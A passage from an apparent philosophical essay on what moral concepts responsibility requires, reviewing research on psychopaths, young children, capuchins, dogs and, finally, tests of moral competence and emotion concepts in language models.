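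*They know the words, but not the music* (Blair, Richell and colleagues, 2006) used priming to test how psychopaths respond to the meaning of words and to their emotional tone. Most people respond faster to "nurse" after "doctor", and to a pleasant word after another pleasant word. The psychopaths in the experiment showed a normal effect of meaning but a smaller emotional effect than other people. They seem to have understood the words but been less affected by whether the words were pleasant.

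Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, whose team included Sinnott-Armstrong, designed a version about morality. Two words flash up one after the other, and the participant has well under a second to say whether the second word names something morally wrong, while ignoring the first. People who see "murder" before "baking" sometimes say, by mistake, that baking is wrong. Cameron and colleagues assume that three things affect the answer. I is the probability that the participant judges the second word as intended. If she fails to, U is the probability that the first word decides her answer. If neither happens, she guesses, and B is the probability that she guesses "wrong". The probability that she condemns baking after seeing "murder" is therefore:

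(1 − I) × U + (1 − I) × (1 − U) × B

For example, if I is 0.8, U is 0.3 and B is 0.5, she will make this mistake 13 per cent of the time. If U is only 0.1, the figure is 11 per cent. Because a big difference in automatic reactions can produce a small difference in mistakes, the researchers estimate U separately.

In four experiments with 235 participants, people who reported more psychopathic traits in themselves tended to have a lower U for morally wrong acts, but not for unpleasant words unrelated to morality. The correlation for morally wrong acts was −0.20, so psychopathic traits accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in U. Sinnott-Armstrong reports a much stronger result from prisons, but gives no figures. He says the effect of morally wrong acts was greatly reduced or absent in prisoners high in psychopathy.

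The reaction may also have little to do with appreciating that something is wrong. In another experiment, Cameron and colleagues tested 63 people on the day North Carolina voted on banning same-sex marriage. Those who had voted for the ban reacted to "gay marriage" much as they reacted to words like "murder", although the effect was weak and the researchers call it preliminary. If there is nothing wrong with same-sex marriage, these voters had the reaction without appreciating any wrong. Conversely, a coroner who has read about killings every day for thirty years may hardly react to the word "murder", even though she knows better than most people what is bad about murder.

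Even so, Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the evidence is good enough to change the law. He would have courts find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure units that specialise in treating them. Godman and Jefferson say that psychopathy currently does not remove criminal responsibility and often makes the sentence heavier. According to Ramplin and Ayob, the only defence likely to succeed for a psychopath in an English murder case is diminished responsibility, which reduces the crime to manslaughter and implies that he was partly responsible.

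Godman and Jefferson offer other reasons to keep blaming psychopaths. Blame reinforces the norms that other people care about, and there is some evidence that holding people with psychopathic traits accountable over time improves their behaviour. We also often can't tell whether someone is a psychopath. These are good reasons to tell a psychopath that he has done wrong, but they would apply just as well if he did not deserve blame.

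### Whether psychopaths have a distinct moral deficit

All of these arguments assume that psychopaths lack some kind of moral understanding, and several recent writers doubt this. Larsen cites an analysis by Marshall and colleagues of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. It found subtle differences in psychopaths' moral judgments but no pronounced deficit. Research on empathy has had mixed results. Larsen therefore thinks the comparison with blindness is largely misleading if it means psychopaths have no moral capacities.

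Other studies suggest that psychopaths differ more in what they do than in what they know. In *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, women in prison rated how serious the wrongs in a set of pictures were, and their ratings did not vary with their psychopathy scores. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment with 102 students in which stronger psychopathic traits went with different choices about what to do in a dilemma, but not with different judgments about what was acceptable. Cima and colleagues conclude that psychopaths know right from wrong "but simply don't care".

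There may be no one thing that all psychopaths lack. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that among 60 offenders, the four groups of traits that make up the checklist score were related to moral decisions in opposing ways. Two men can therefore have the same score for different reasons. One might be cold and careful, and the other impulsive but sometimes sorry afterwards. This could also help explain why the emotional traits predicted how well prisoners did in the forced-choice task but total scores did not.

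Larsen still keeps the comparison. He points out that blindness is a symptom with many causes, and that it comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which poor sight becomes blindness. Moral blindness could be like this too. To explain why weak emotions would cause it, he adopts Jesse Prinz's theory that believing something is wrong is being disposed to feel bad about it. On that theory, a prisoner who calmly says that murder is wrong, but would feel nothing if he saw a murder, does not believe what he says.

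Most of the support for the claim that psychopaths are morally blind comes from the theory, not from evidence about the prisoners. Semler, who thinks that moral concepts do not have to be felt, could say that such a prisoner knows murder is wrong. Many psychopaths seem to use moral concepts fairly well, so the argument from missing concepts excuses them only if responsibility also requires feeling.

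A diagnosis of psychopathy therefore does not settle whether someone is to blame. The patient who let out the dog may have had little idea of what brothers owe each other. But he knew that losing the dog would hurt his brother, and he took off its collar to make the dog harder to find. That seems enough to blame him for hurting his brother, even if he could not have understood the act as a betrayal.

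## Children and animals: which moral concepts come before responsibility

If a four-year-old had let the brother's dog out and taken off its collar, most people would blame him much less than they blame the patient, and nobody would blame the dog for running away. Children acquire moral concepts gradually, so we can compare the order in which they acquire them with the ages at which people start to blame them. But as children learn these concepts, they also get better at controlling themselves and foreseeing consequences, and either of these might be what makes them responsible. Behaviour in a toddler or a monkey that looks like guilt or a sense of fairness may also have a simpler explanation.

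### When children understand that words can hurt

The office agent understood physical injury but not ridicule, whereas children seem to learn early that people can hurt each other without touching. In *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations* (2001), Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson asked children as young as three, as well as older participants, to judge cases of psychological harm, including some in which people had unusual reactions. Suppose a boy jumps out at a girl to upset her, but she loves being frightened and laughs. Someone who judged only by the outcome would not punish him, but someone who judged only by his intention would. If he had meant to amuse her and she had cried, their judgments would be reversed.

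Younger children tended to punish according to the outcome. Older participants more often went by the intention, or punished only if both the intention and the outcome were bad. But even the three-year-olds could take a person's unusual point of view into account. A child who had only memorised a list of nasty acts, such as frightening people or calling them names, would condemn those acts regardless of how the victim felt. So the three-year-olds seem to have had at least a rough concept of being hurt without being injured, which the office agent did not have on Monday.

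Children can have this concept and still fail to see that it applies. The philosopher Paul Shapiro, whom Simoneau-Gilbert quotes, would hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister, but not for loudly drawing attention to a disabled person in the street. This seems right, because although the boy may know that words can hurt people, he doesn't realize that his remark will hurt someone.

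Older children are still learning when words do harm. For *Children's Judgments about Psychological Harm in Social Context* (1995), Helwig, Hildebrandt and Turiel told 72 children aged 6 to 11 stories about name-calling, some of it part of a game, and compared their judgments with judgments about physical harm. When the name-calling was part of a game, judgments of both the name-caller and the victim's reaction differed by age.

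Heck, Bregant and Kinzler (2021) point out in *There Are No Band-Aids for Emotions* that researchers have studied emotional harm less than injuries, so it would be rash to name an exact age at which children first tell the two apart. But the evidence does not suggest that children spend years understanding only bodily harm.

### Making amends and hiding

In a 2017 experiment, Jesse Drummond and colleagues led 32 toddlers, about two and a half years old on average, to believe that they had broken an adult's toy. Some told the adult what had happened and tried to mend the toy. Others avoided the adult and seldom confessed or tried to mend it. When an adult was later upset, the children who had confessed and tried to mend the toy helped more often than those who had avoided its owner.

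The toddlers' behaviour doesn't show that the first group felt guilt or that the second felt shame. A toddler who mends a toy may feel sorry for its owner, or may simply like things to be in one piece, without any idea that she has done wrong. A toddler who avoids an adult may only be afraid of getting into trouble, whereas to feel shame she would also have to think less of herself.

In 2016, Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello published an experiment designed to separate these explanations. They tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds, varying whether the child or someone else caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. The two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when someone had been harmed, regardless of who had caused it, which suggests sympathy. The three-year-olds did the most when they had caused the harm themselves.

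This is good evidence that three-year-olds connect another person's trouble with something they themselves have done. They need that connection to respond to a complaint, because someone who is only sorry that a toy is broken has no more reason to apologise than a bystander. But the experiment does not show that they distinguish guilt from shame, since they could feel responsible for the damage without having a concept of either emotion.

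### When children refuse unequal shares

Peter Blake and colleagues (2015) studied fairness in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An adult divided treats between the two children, either equally or with four for one child and one for the other. One of the children then decided whether to accept the split, which gave them both their shares, or refuse it, which left them both with nothing.

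In all seven societies, children came to refuse offers that gave them the smaller share, usually by middle childhood. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also tend to refuse the larger share. Refusing the larger share is better evidence of a concern for fairness. A child who refuses one treat when her partner would get four may be envious, but envy cannot explain refusing four treats when her partner would get only one. She might still be trying to look generous, since her partner is watching.

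Children who accept the larger share may still have the concept of fairness. In 2013, Craig Smith, Blake and Paul Harris reported that children as young as three said they should share stickers equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds generally did so when they had stickers to share. The younger children predicted that they would keep more for themselves. A four-year-old who keeps more understands the rule, and her parents can reasonably tell her off.

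### Nailer's two stages

Nailer uses a theory by the psychologist Josef Perner to work out when children become moral agents. According to Perner, an infant in her first year has a single model of how things are. In her second year she can also imagine a different situation, for instance by pretending a banana is a telephone while knowing it is a banana. At about three and a half or four, she begins to understand that a person's picture of the world can be wrong. For example, if she is told that a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out, the child can say that he will look for it in the green cupboard.

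Nailer argues that wanting someone else not to suffer requires the second stage, and that respect for autonomy, concern for fairness and judgments about what one should do require the third. He therefore dates basic moral agency from around 18 months, and flexible moral agency, which includes being able to justify one's actions, from no earlier than about three and a half years.

Other abilities appear at similar ages. Toddlers begin to pretend between 12 and 18 months. Between 18 and 21 months, most pass the mirror test, in which they have to notice a mark on their own face. In a version of "Simon says", children had to obey a toy elephant and ignore a toy bear. Those who had just turned three usually obeyed both, but those a few months older got 76 per cent of trials right.

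The experiments on making amends fit this account fairly well. The two-year-olds seemed to want to help someone in trouble, whoever had caused it, as basic moral agents would, while the three-year-olds were beginning to treat their own part in it as important. But pretending that a banana is a telephone shows only that a toddler has a mental ability Nailer thinks moral desires require, not that she wants anybody to feel better.

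The later age is also uncertain. Infants of 15 months have seemed surprised when someone looked for an object where it actually was, despite falsely believing it was elsewhere. Nailer suspects that the infants had only learned a rule, such as that people look for things where they left them. This is reasonable, since such a rule would explain their reaction.

### The ages at which people and the law blame children

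Parents usually start telling children off long before they think them fully responsible. Strawson says parents of young children adopt "a kind of compromise" between resentment and the objective attitude. Daphne Brandenburg (also discussed by Simoneau-Gilbert) thinks young children are open to reproach but not to blame. In her view, reproach helps them see what they have overlooked, while blame is reserved for those who saw it and disregarded it. This distinction fits the boy who points at a stranger, but it is harder to apply to a four-year-old who bites his sister because he knows it will make her cry.

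Criminal responsibility begins much later, at 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. By the age of eight, children can usually explain what is wrong with stealing, distinguish accidents from deliberate harm and complain about unfair treatment, so a lack of moral concepts cannot explain most of this delay. Lawmakers also have to consider whether children can control themselves and whether punishment would do them more harm than good.

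English law once came closer to the argument from missing concepts. Under the old common-law rule, a child under seven could not commit a crime, and a child between seven and fourteen could be guilty only if the prosecution proved that he knew the act was seriously wrong. Parliament later raised the lower age to ten, and in 1998 it abolished the special requirement for older children. That requirement depended on what a particular child understood about a particular act, which matters more to a philosopher than the child's age but is much harder for a court to determine.

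### Capuchins and unequal pay

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which capuchin monkeys exchanged a small stone for food. When two monkeys side by side both got cucumber, they nearly always completed the exchange. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to hand over the stone or to take the cucumber. They refused most often when their partner got a grape without doing anything for it.

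The monkeys seemed to be objecting to unequal rewards, but they may have refused the lesser food simply because they had seen a grape and wanted it. Brosnan and de Waal tried to rule this out by also putting grapes where there was no other monkey. Refusals rose there too, but they became less common as the session went on, whereas refusals became more common when a partner was getting grapes.

Other researchers failed to repeat the result. In 2006, Peter Roma and colleagues found that the monkeys' reactions depended on whether they had recently been getting grapes themselves, not on what their partner got. A team led by Dominique Dubreuil also found no sign that capuchins were objecting to inequality itself rather than to missing out on better food. In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues combined 60,430 observations from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence that animals in such experiments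 object to unequal treatment.

Herdt (2023), in *Responsible Agency*, argues that resentment is not unique to humans. Part of her evidence is that capuchins get angry if they receive cucumber when they can see strawberries, though they are content with cucumber when there are no strawberries. But we would expect the same reaction from a disappointed monkey with no idea of fairness. Disappointment alone can cause anger, as it does when people get angry with vending machines.

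She has better evidence from an experiment with chimpanzees by Keith Jensen and colleagues. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table from which another chimpanzee was eating. It often did so if the other had stolen its food, but not simply because the other had food and it had none. This suggests that chimpanzees distinguish being robbed from being worse off, as people do when they complain of theft, though the behaviour does not require a concept of fairness. A sceptic can reply that the thief had just angered the other chimpanzee by pulling its food away. To exclude this explanation, an experiment would have to compare theft with an equally annoying loss that the other chimpanzee caused by accident.

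### The dog's guilty look

Many owners say their dog knows when it has been bad, because it lowers its head, looks away and slinks off. Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009 with 14 dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then told the owner, not always truthfully, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners scolded dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly.

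The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had the greatest effect on dogs that had done nothing wrong. The simplest explanation is that the look is a way of placating an angry owner.

The experiment removes the evidence most owners rely on to conclude that their dogs feel guilty, though a dog could still feel guilty without showing it. A test for guilt would have to show, as the experiment with three-year-olds did, that the animal behaves differently when it caused the trouble itself, even if nobody is angry with it.

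Simoneau-Gilbert argues that dogs can be responsible for some things partly because they understand human anger and adjust to it. They also approach people who have scolded them, wagging their tails, apparently to make up. Horowitz's result makes this less convincing, because a dog that responds in the same way whether or not it ate the treat understands that its owner is angry but does not seem to understand what the anger is about. It does not even seem to know that it is being accused of something, as a person who apologises for everything would.

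### Rowlands's moral subjects

Mark Rowlands thinks that some animals act morally but are not responsible for what they do. Philosophers usually distinguish moral agents from moral patients, whose interests matter morally. Rowlands (2012) adds moral subjects, which are at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. Pierce (2013), in a review that shares the title of Rowlands's book, *Can Animals Be Moral?*, writes that he considers all moral agents to be moral subjects, but not all moral subjects to be moral agents.

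Rowlands often uses the example of a dog in Chile that ran into traffic and dragged an injured dog off a busy road. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, sets out the reasoning, which in brief is:

(1) A moral subject is an agent that moral considerations can motivate to act.

(2) An emotion with moral content can motivate an agent in this way.

(3) Some animals have emotions with moral content.

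(4) So some animals are moral subjects.

For Rowlands, an emotion has moral content if it is misguided unless some moral claim is true. A dog's distress at another dog's suffering, for example, is misguided unless that suffering is bad. The dog does not need to be able to think "this is bad", just as a person can be right to fear a spider without knowing anything about venom.

This definition includes too much. If torturing people for fun is always wrong, then that moral claim is true whenever a mouse's fear of a cat is not misguided, but only because it is true all the time. Rowlands therefore needs to require that the facts that make the emotion appropriate also make the moral claim true. The injured dog's suffering seems to meet this requirement, since it makes both the rescuer's distress appropriate and the situation bad.

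Rowlands's argument is also easier to accept than his examples. A dog that drags another off the road might do so because it wants its companion back, and one incident cannot show its motive. In 1964, Stanley Wechkin and colleagues found that most rhesus monkeys would go without food if getting it meant giving another monkey an electric shock. One monkey refused to eat for twelve days. But a monkey that cares only about avoiding the sound of screaming would do the same. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the monkeys an easy way to stop hearing the screams without stopping the shocks.

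Rowlands thinks that even if such animals are moral subjects, no one should hold them responsible. In IAI's *Animal Morality*, he calls the medieval practice of putting animals on trial silly. He thinks a responsible agent must understand what it is doing, what will probably follow and how to evaluate the consequences. He would not call animals moral agents because they understand so little of this.

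Delon thinks this position is unstable. A quality-of-will theory of responsibility seems to imply that an animal deserves praise if it acts for moral reasons, so if it does not deserve praise, perhaps it was not acting for moral reasons in the full sense. The same reasoning applies to blame, which defenders of animal morality discuss less often. If an elephant deserves praise for trying to help a dying member of another family, then chimpanzees that brutally kill infants may deserve blame.

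Rowlands replies with the case of two ten-year-old English boys who abducted and murdered a small child in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil, even though he considers the boys too young to be responsible. Delon points out that a court convicted them, so the case is not an uncontroversial example of evil without responsibility. Many people would also say the boys were partly responsible because they understood a good deal of what they were doing.

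However, Rowlands can defend his distinction without this example, by comparing the Chilean dog with a two-year-old who comforts a crying stranger. We naturally admire both, but it would be odd to ask either to justify what it did. If responsibility includes having to answer for one's actions, Rowlands can accept that the dog and the child acted for another's sake but deny that they are responsible. Delon's objection is stronger against someone who thinks that praise requires only good will.

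Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, thinks that animals can control their behaviour by unconsciously selecting among their motives, but are not fully responsible because they are unaware of their reasons as reasons. Ring argues in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at, and so wrongly denies that animals are responsible. Ring is right that many responsible adults rarely examine their reasons, but they can usually say why they did something when somebody complains, and there is no comparable evidence about dogs.

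### Catching another's distress

Simoneau-Gilbert starts from something simpler than Rowlands's moral emotions. Emotional contagion is catching another's feeling, as when one baby's crying sets off another. She argues that it can give an animal access to a moral fact, even if the animal has no concept of badness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

(1) Suffering is bad for the one who suffers, because of how it feels.

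(2) An animal that suffers experiences what makes suffering bad.

(3) In emotional contagion, an animal can suffer because another is suffering, and its feeling can be directed at the other.

(4) So emotional contagion can give an animal access to the badness of another's suffering.

She illustrates this with Liam, a four-month-old who watches his twin sister cry, becomes more and more uncomfortable and starts crying himself. Critics say babies like Liam confuse other people's feelings with their own. But newborns tend to cry when they hear another baby, not when they hear a recording of themselves, so they may already make some distinction between the two. She also argues that Liam does not have to want to help, because an agent can learn that something is bad without being moved to do anything about it.

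Step (3) is the weakest. Liam's discomfort lets him experience what is bad about his own state, which may resemble his sister's. To have access to the badness of *her* state, he must also be aware that she is the one suffering. Simoneau-Gilbert accepts this, and says that a newborn who cries only because another baby is crying lacks such access. But then access depends partly on recognising that somebody else is in distress, which is close to having a concept of distress.

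Animals can also respond to distress that is not real. In one of her examples, Valerie pretends to sob to see what her dog will do, and it puts its head in her lap. The dog is responding to a usual sign of suffering, but it cannot work out that she is pretending. Comforting somebody is therefore weak evidence of understanding how they feel. The example does not refute the argument, though, since actors fool people too.

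Simoneau-Gilbert then argues that if an animal can also recognise that someone is causing suffering on purpose, it has access to what makes the act wrong. It might then meet the less demanding version of the epistemic condition, which does not require believing that the act is wrong. An example would be a dog that bites a child out of spite, knowing that the bite hurts.

This is the best case for holding an animal responsible, though only in a limited way. The bite might show ill will, and so be attributable to the dog. But accountability also involves being able to answer a complaint, and Horowitz's experiment gives no reason to think that dogs can connect a complaint with what they did. Scolding the dog may still be useful, as it may be with a child of 18 months.

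### A threshold or degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert rejects thresholds partly because children develop gradually. The evidence about children certainly counts against a high threshold. Rhodes and Chalik (2013) found that children treat harm between members of different groups more like breaking an explicit rule than like violating an obligation people have to one another regardless of rules. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that this tendency lasts from about age three to nine. If responsibility required seeing that morality protects everyone equally, then neither eight-year-olds nor the many adults who care much less about foreigners would be responsible for hitting their friends.

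But "partly responsible" can mean less responsible for everything or responsible for fewer things. Rowlands imagines Babe, a pig that steals turnips, and thinks it would be absurd to give her a milder punishment than a human thief would get. Simoneau-Gilbert replies that a less developed agent is responsible for fewer things, not slightly responsible for everything. Babe may not understand that turnips can belong to anybody. If so, she is not to blame at all for taking them, even if she could be to blame for biting someone.

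Children seem to become responsible for one kind of wrong after another. A child can be to blame for hitting his sister before he can be to blame for an insensitive remark, and he may learn why taking the bigger share is unfair before he learns why betraying a secret is wrong. How much he is to blame for each can also vary, since a tired four-year-old who knows he should not hit has less self-control than his father.

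There still seems to be a low threshold for accountability. A child who cannot connect someone's complaint with anything he did is not yet accountable for anything, however much he dislikes hearing other people cry. The experiments on making amends suggest that children begin to make this connection at about three. The exact age matters less than whether a particular child can make the connection, and some children will do so earlier for a broken toy than for hurt feelings.

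The capuchin and dog experiments do not show that these animals have reached this threshold, but they do not rule out that some animals have. Apes are harder to judge. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that apes looked towards the place where a person with a false belief would search, although Nailer could explain this in the same way as the similar infant results. A more relevant experiment would test whether an ape that had accidentally damaged another's food or nest did more to put things right than when somebody else had caused the damage. The experimenters would also have to make sure that nobody was angry.

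## Testing an artificial agent for moral concepts

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. It can explain at length why someone ought to apologise, whereas an ape cannot explain why it mended another ape's nest. This makes language models easy to question, but they are hard to test for moral concepts because the writing they learned from already contains most of the answers.

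### The moral Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Fifty years later, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version, in which the interrogator can talk only about morality. The machine passes if interrogators cannot pick it out more often than they would by guessing. One advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide first which moral theory is correct.

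Allen and colleagues saw that a machine could fail the test by being too good, since an interrogator might recognise it by its unusual patience or honesty. They therefore considered a comparative version of the test, in which the interrogator reads about the actions of a person and a machine and says which of them acted less morally. The machine passes if interrogators don't choose it more often than the person. They worried that this standard might be too low, because the person might also have behaved badly.

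A 2024 experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues suggests that the two versions can give different results. They showed 299 Americans moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better in almost every respect, including how virtuous and trustworthy they seemed. But when asked to identify the computer's evaluations, they did better than chance, perhaps because the computer's were better.

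Parthemore and Whitby object to any pass-or-fail test of moral agency. They argue that Turing meant his imitation game to change how people think about thinking, not to define intelligence. He predicted only that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, a standard that language models have since met. Because Parthemore and Whitby tie moral agency to responsibility, they think such a test would be "grossly unethical". They argue that people would draw too many conclusions from a single failure, and that nobody gives human beings a test like this.

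This is a good reason not to let an agent's whole moral status depend on one conversation. It is a weaker objection to yes-or-no decisions in general, since courts have to decide whether a defendant is responsible. I think a more serious problem is that a single result doesn't show what the agent does and doesn't understand. On Monday, the office agent could have talked sensibly for hours about hitting, stealing and breaking promises, but whether it passed would have depended on whether the interrogator happened to mention ridicule.

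### Mapping a concept instead

Parthemore and Whitby would rather map an agent's concepts. They borrow the idea from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who treats a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. Each shade of colour, for example, is a point in a space whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. A shade counts as red if it lies closer to the best example of red than to the best example of any other colour.

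Parthemore and Whitby bring very different concepts into one space by using three axes that they think all concepts share: generality, abstraction and alternatives. Their example is the concept LIE. Along the axis of generality, a lie is a kind of moral action, cheating on one's taxes is a kind of lie, and cheating on one's 2012 income taxes is more specific still. Along the axis of abstraction, a lie told to cover another lie is more abstract than an ordinary lie, while a mask, which presents a false face, is more concrete. Along the axis of alternatives, some feature of the lie changes, such as whether the speaker leaves out an important fact (a lie of omission) or adds a false statement (a lie of commission).

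Guilt could be mapped the same way. "Feeling bad about oneself" is more general, guilt about having read Vera's diary is more specific, and guilt about not feeling guilty is more abstract. Changing the object of the feeling from something one did to a defect in oneself gives shame. An agent whose map lacked this step would have one concept where English speakers have two, but that would not imply that it was not a moral agent.

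Maps like this depend heavily on who draws them. For example, it is debatable whether a mask is a concrete sort of lie, since a surgeon's mask deceives nobody. Parthemore and Whitby have written a mind-mapping program to help people set out their own understanding of a topic. But a language model could fill in a map of LIE from what it has learned from dictionaries and ethics textbooks, so the map needs support from the agent's behaviour.

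For this, they use the behavioural signs mentioned earlier, such as moving between principles and cases and showing surprise at a violation. They adapt these signs from Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels's work on the concepts animals have. Surprise is the easiest sign for a language model to fake, since it can just write "I'm shocked". It would be better evidence if the agent checked whether it had misread the message, or asked what could have led a friend to behave like that.

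Applying principles to cases is harder to fake, and some models have done it badly. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which José Luiz Nunes and colleagues gave language models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. The models answered each questionnaire consistently, but their judgments about the concrete wrongs conflicted with the values they endorsed. Many people who value honesty also see nothing wrong with a small lie to the tax office, but the models' inconsistency is still a failure.

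### Why a good answer is weak evidence

Descartes thought that using words to suit endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it. Language models now do it fairly well. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, say this tempts people into "linguistic pareidolia". Much as people see faces in clouds, readers take fluent text as a sign of a mind, even if the text is not enough evidence of one. They add that attributing mental capacities to a machine is not always a mistake.

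In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues apply a similar caution to morality. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains that tests that assess only answers face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

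*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy with mathematics to argue that predicting people's moral judgments does not amount to moral competence. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, so it would not count as good at mathematics. The paper also cites an experiment in which Joshua Albrecht and colleagues reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording the questions without changing anything morally relevant.

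Libert and colleagues turned this into a test that does not require anyone to know the right verdict. They gave nine models three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors a factory and detects a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review before intervening. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it decides whether to answer a question about a financial firm's data policy or just send a link. They worded each scenario in five ways and set the stakes at five levels. The leak, for instance, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each combination 100 times.

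If a model is responding to the harm, rewording the story should not change its decisions, and raising the stakes should shift them in only one direction, if at all. No model met the researchers' standards of coherence in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Doing well in one job also did not predict doing well in another.

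A model that recommends the expensive plan under one wording but not another is not reliably responding to the customer's situation. But Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, and a very small change can alter the choice of an agent that is nearly undecided. They also did not give the test to people, whose decisions can depend on wording. The results are therefore good evidence that these models use moral concepts unreliably, but weaker evidence that the models lack those concepts.

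### Finding what matters in a messy story

Kilov and colleagues noticed that the dilemmas in most tests already pick out much of what is morally relevant. The dilemmas use words like "steal" and "save", leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, and end with a question about what to do. In real life, an agent first has to notice which details matter.

The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from earlier research. Six language models and a group of ordinary people had to identify the morally relevant features in each, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people at any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

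The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories, with the morally loaded words removed and the relevant features surrounded by irrelevant detail. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, but the models were no worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but the differences were not large. They estimated a score β for each model such that the probability of a judge preferring its answer to the human one is:

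e^β / (1 + e^β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying features, −0.35, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time (50 per cent would be a tie). The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer from each model, so the models were compared with unusually careful people. Professional philosophers did no better than the other people, which may mean that their training did not help or that the judges could not tell that it did. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

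One of the researchers, Seth Lazar, has since argued that such results make language models look worse than they are. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Models' essays typically covered only 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked three leading models to write the lists themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models' lists included 83 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points.

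The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. Across comparisons with 11 models, a point about humiliation or shame appeared only on the model's list 47 times and only on the philosopher's list 4 times. So today's language models do not seem to share the ignorance that the office agent had on Monday, at least when they make lists.

However, it is easier to list considerations than to notice the important ones, because someone who mentions everything that could matter will mention most of what does. Even a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, included 81 per cent of the philosophers' points in its lists, though its essays scored only 54 per cent. This suggests that many of the points come up in almost any dilemma. Also, a language model judged whether the points on the two lists matched. As Kierans and colleagues point out, mentioning a consideration is different from using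 it in one's reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar did not retest the messy stories, and they accept that a model could do well on their task but fail when it has to pick out what matters for itself. Both sets of results can therefore be right. The models can state many moral considerations but might still miss Vera's empty chair in a long report about office supplies.

### Guilt and shame in people and models

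*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests how sharply language models separate one emotion from another. In its latest version, researchers asked people in the United States and eight language models to imagine being in everyday situations and feeling a particular emotion. The 270 situations covered 15 emotions, with 18 situations each for guilt and shame. For each situation, participants answered 17 questions, such as how unpleasant it was, how responsible they felt, and how far circumstances beyond anyone's control had caused it. The researchers kept the answers of 41 people.

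The models separated the emotions more sharply than people did, and their answers varied less across situations involving the same emotion. The ratio of the average distance between emotions to the average spread within each emotion was 1.29 for people and between 1.90 and 2.53 for the models.

Guilt and shame were among the hardest emotions to tell apart. A simple statistical program, trained to identify the emotion from the answers, wrongly labelled 47 per cent of the shame situations as guilt when the answers came from people, and 23 per cent when they came from models. Another program, limited to guilt and shame, was right 55 per cent of the time for people, barely better than chance. For the models, its accuracy ranged from 56 per cent for QwQ 32B to 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

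If moral responsibility required separating guilt from shame this sharply, Gemini 3.7 Flash would meet the requirement better than most people. But the 17 questions did not cover the differences that philosophers and psychologists emphasise, such as whether the feeling is about an act or about oneself, and whether one wants to apologise or hide. People might have distinguished the two emotions easily if the researchers had asked about these differences. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most useful question for telling them apart was whether one turns one's attention towards the cause of the feeling or away from it, which is at least related to hiding.

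A sharp separation between guilt and shame also does not necessarily show better understanding. A woman who forgets her father's birthday may feel guilty about forgetting it and ashamed of being the kind of daughter who forgets. Someone who insists that she must feel only one of these understands her less well than someone who sees that she feels both.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a language model in far more detail than they can an ape or a prisoner. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts. These are patterns of activity that track emotions such as curiosity, frustration and desperation in a conversation.

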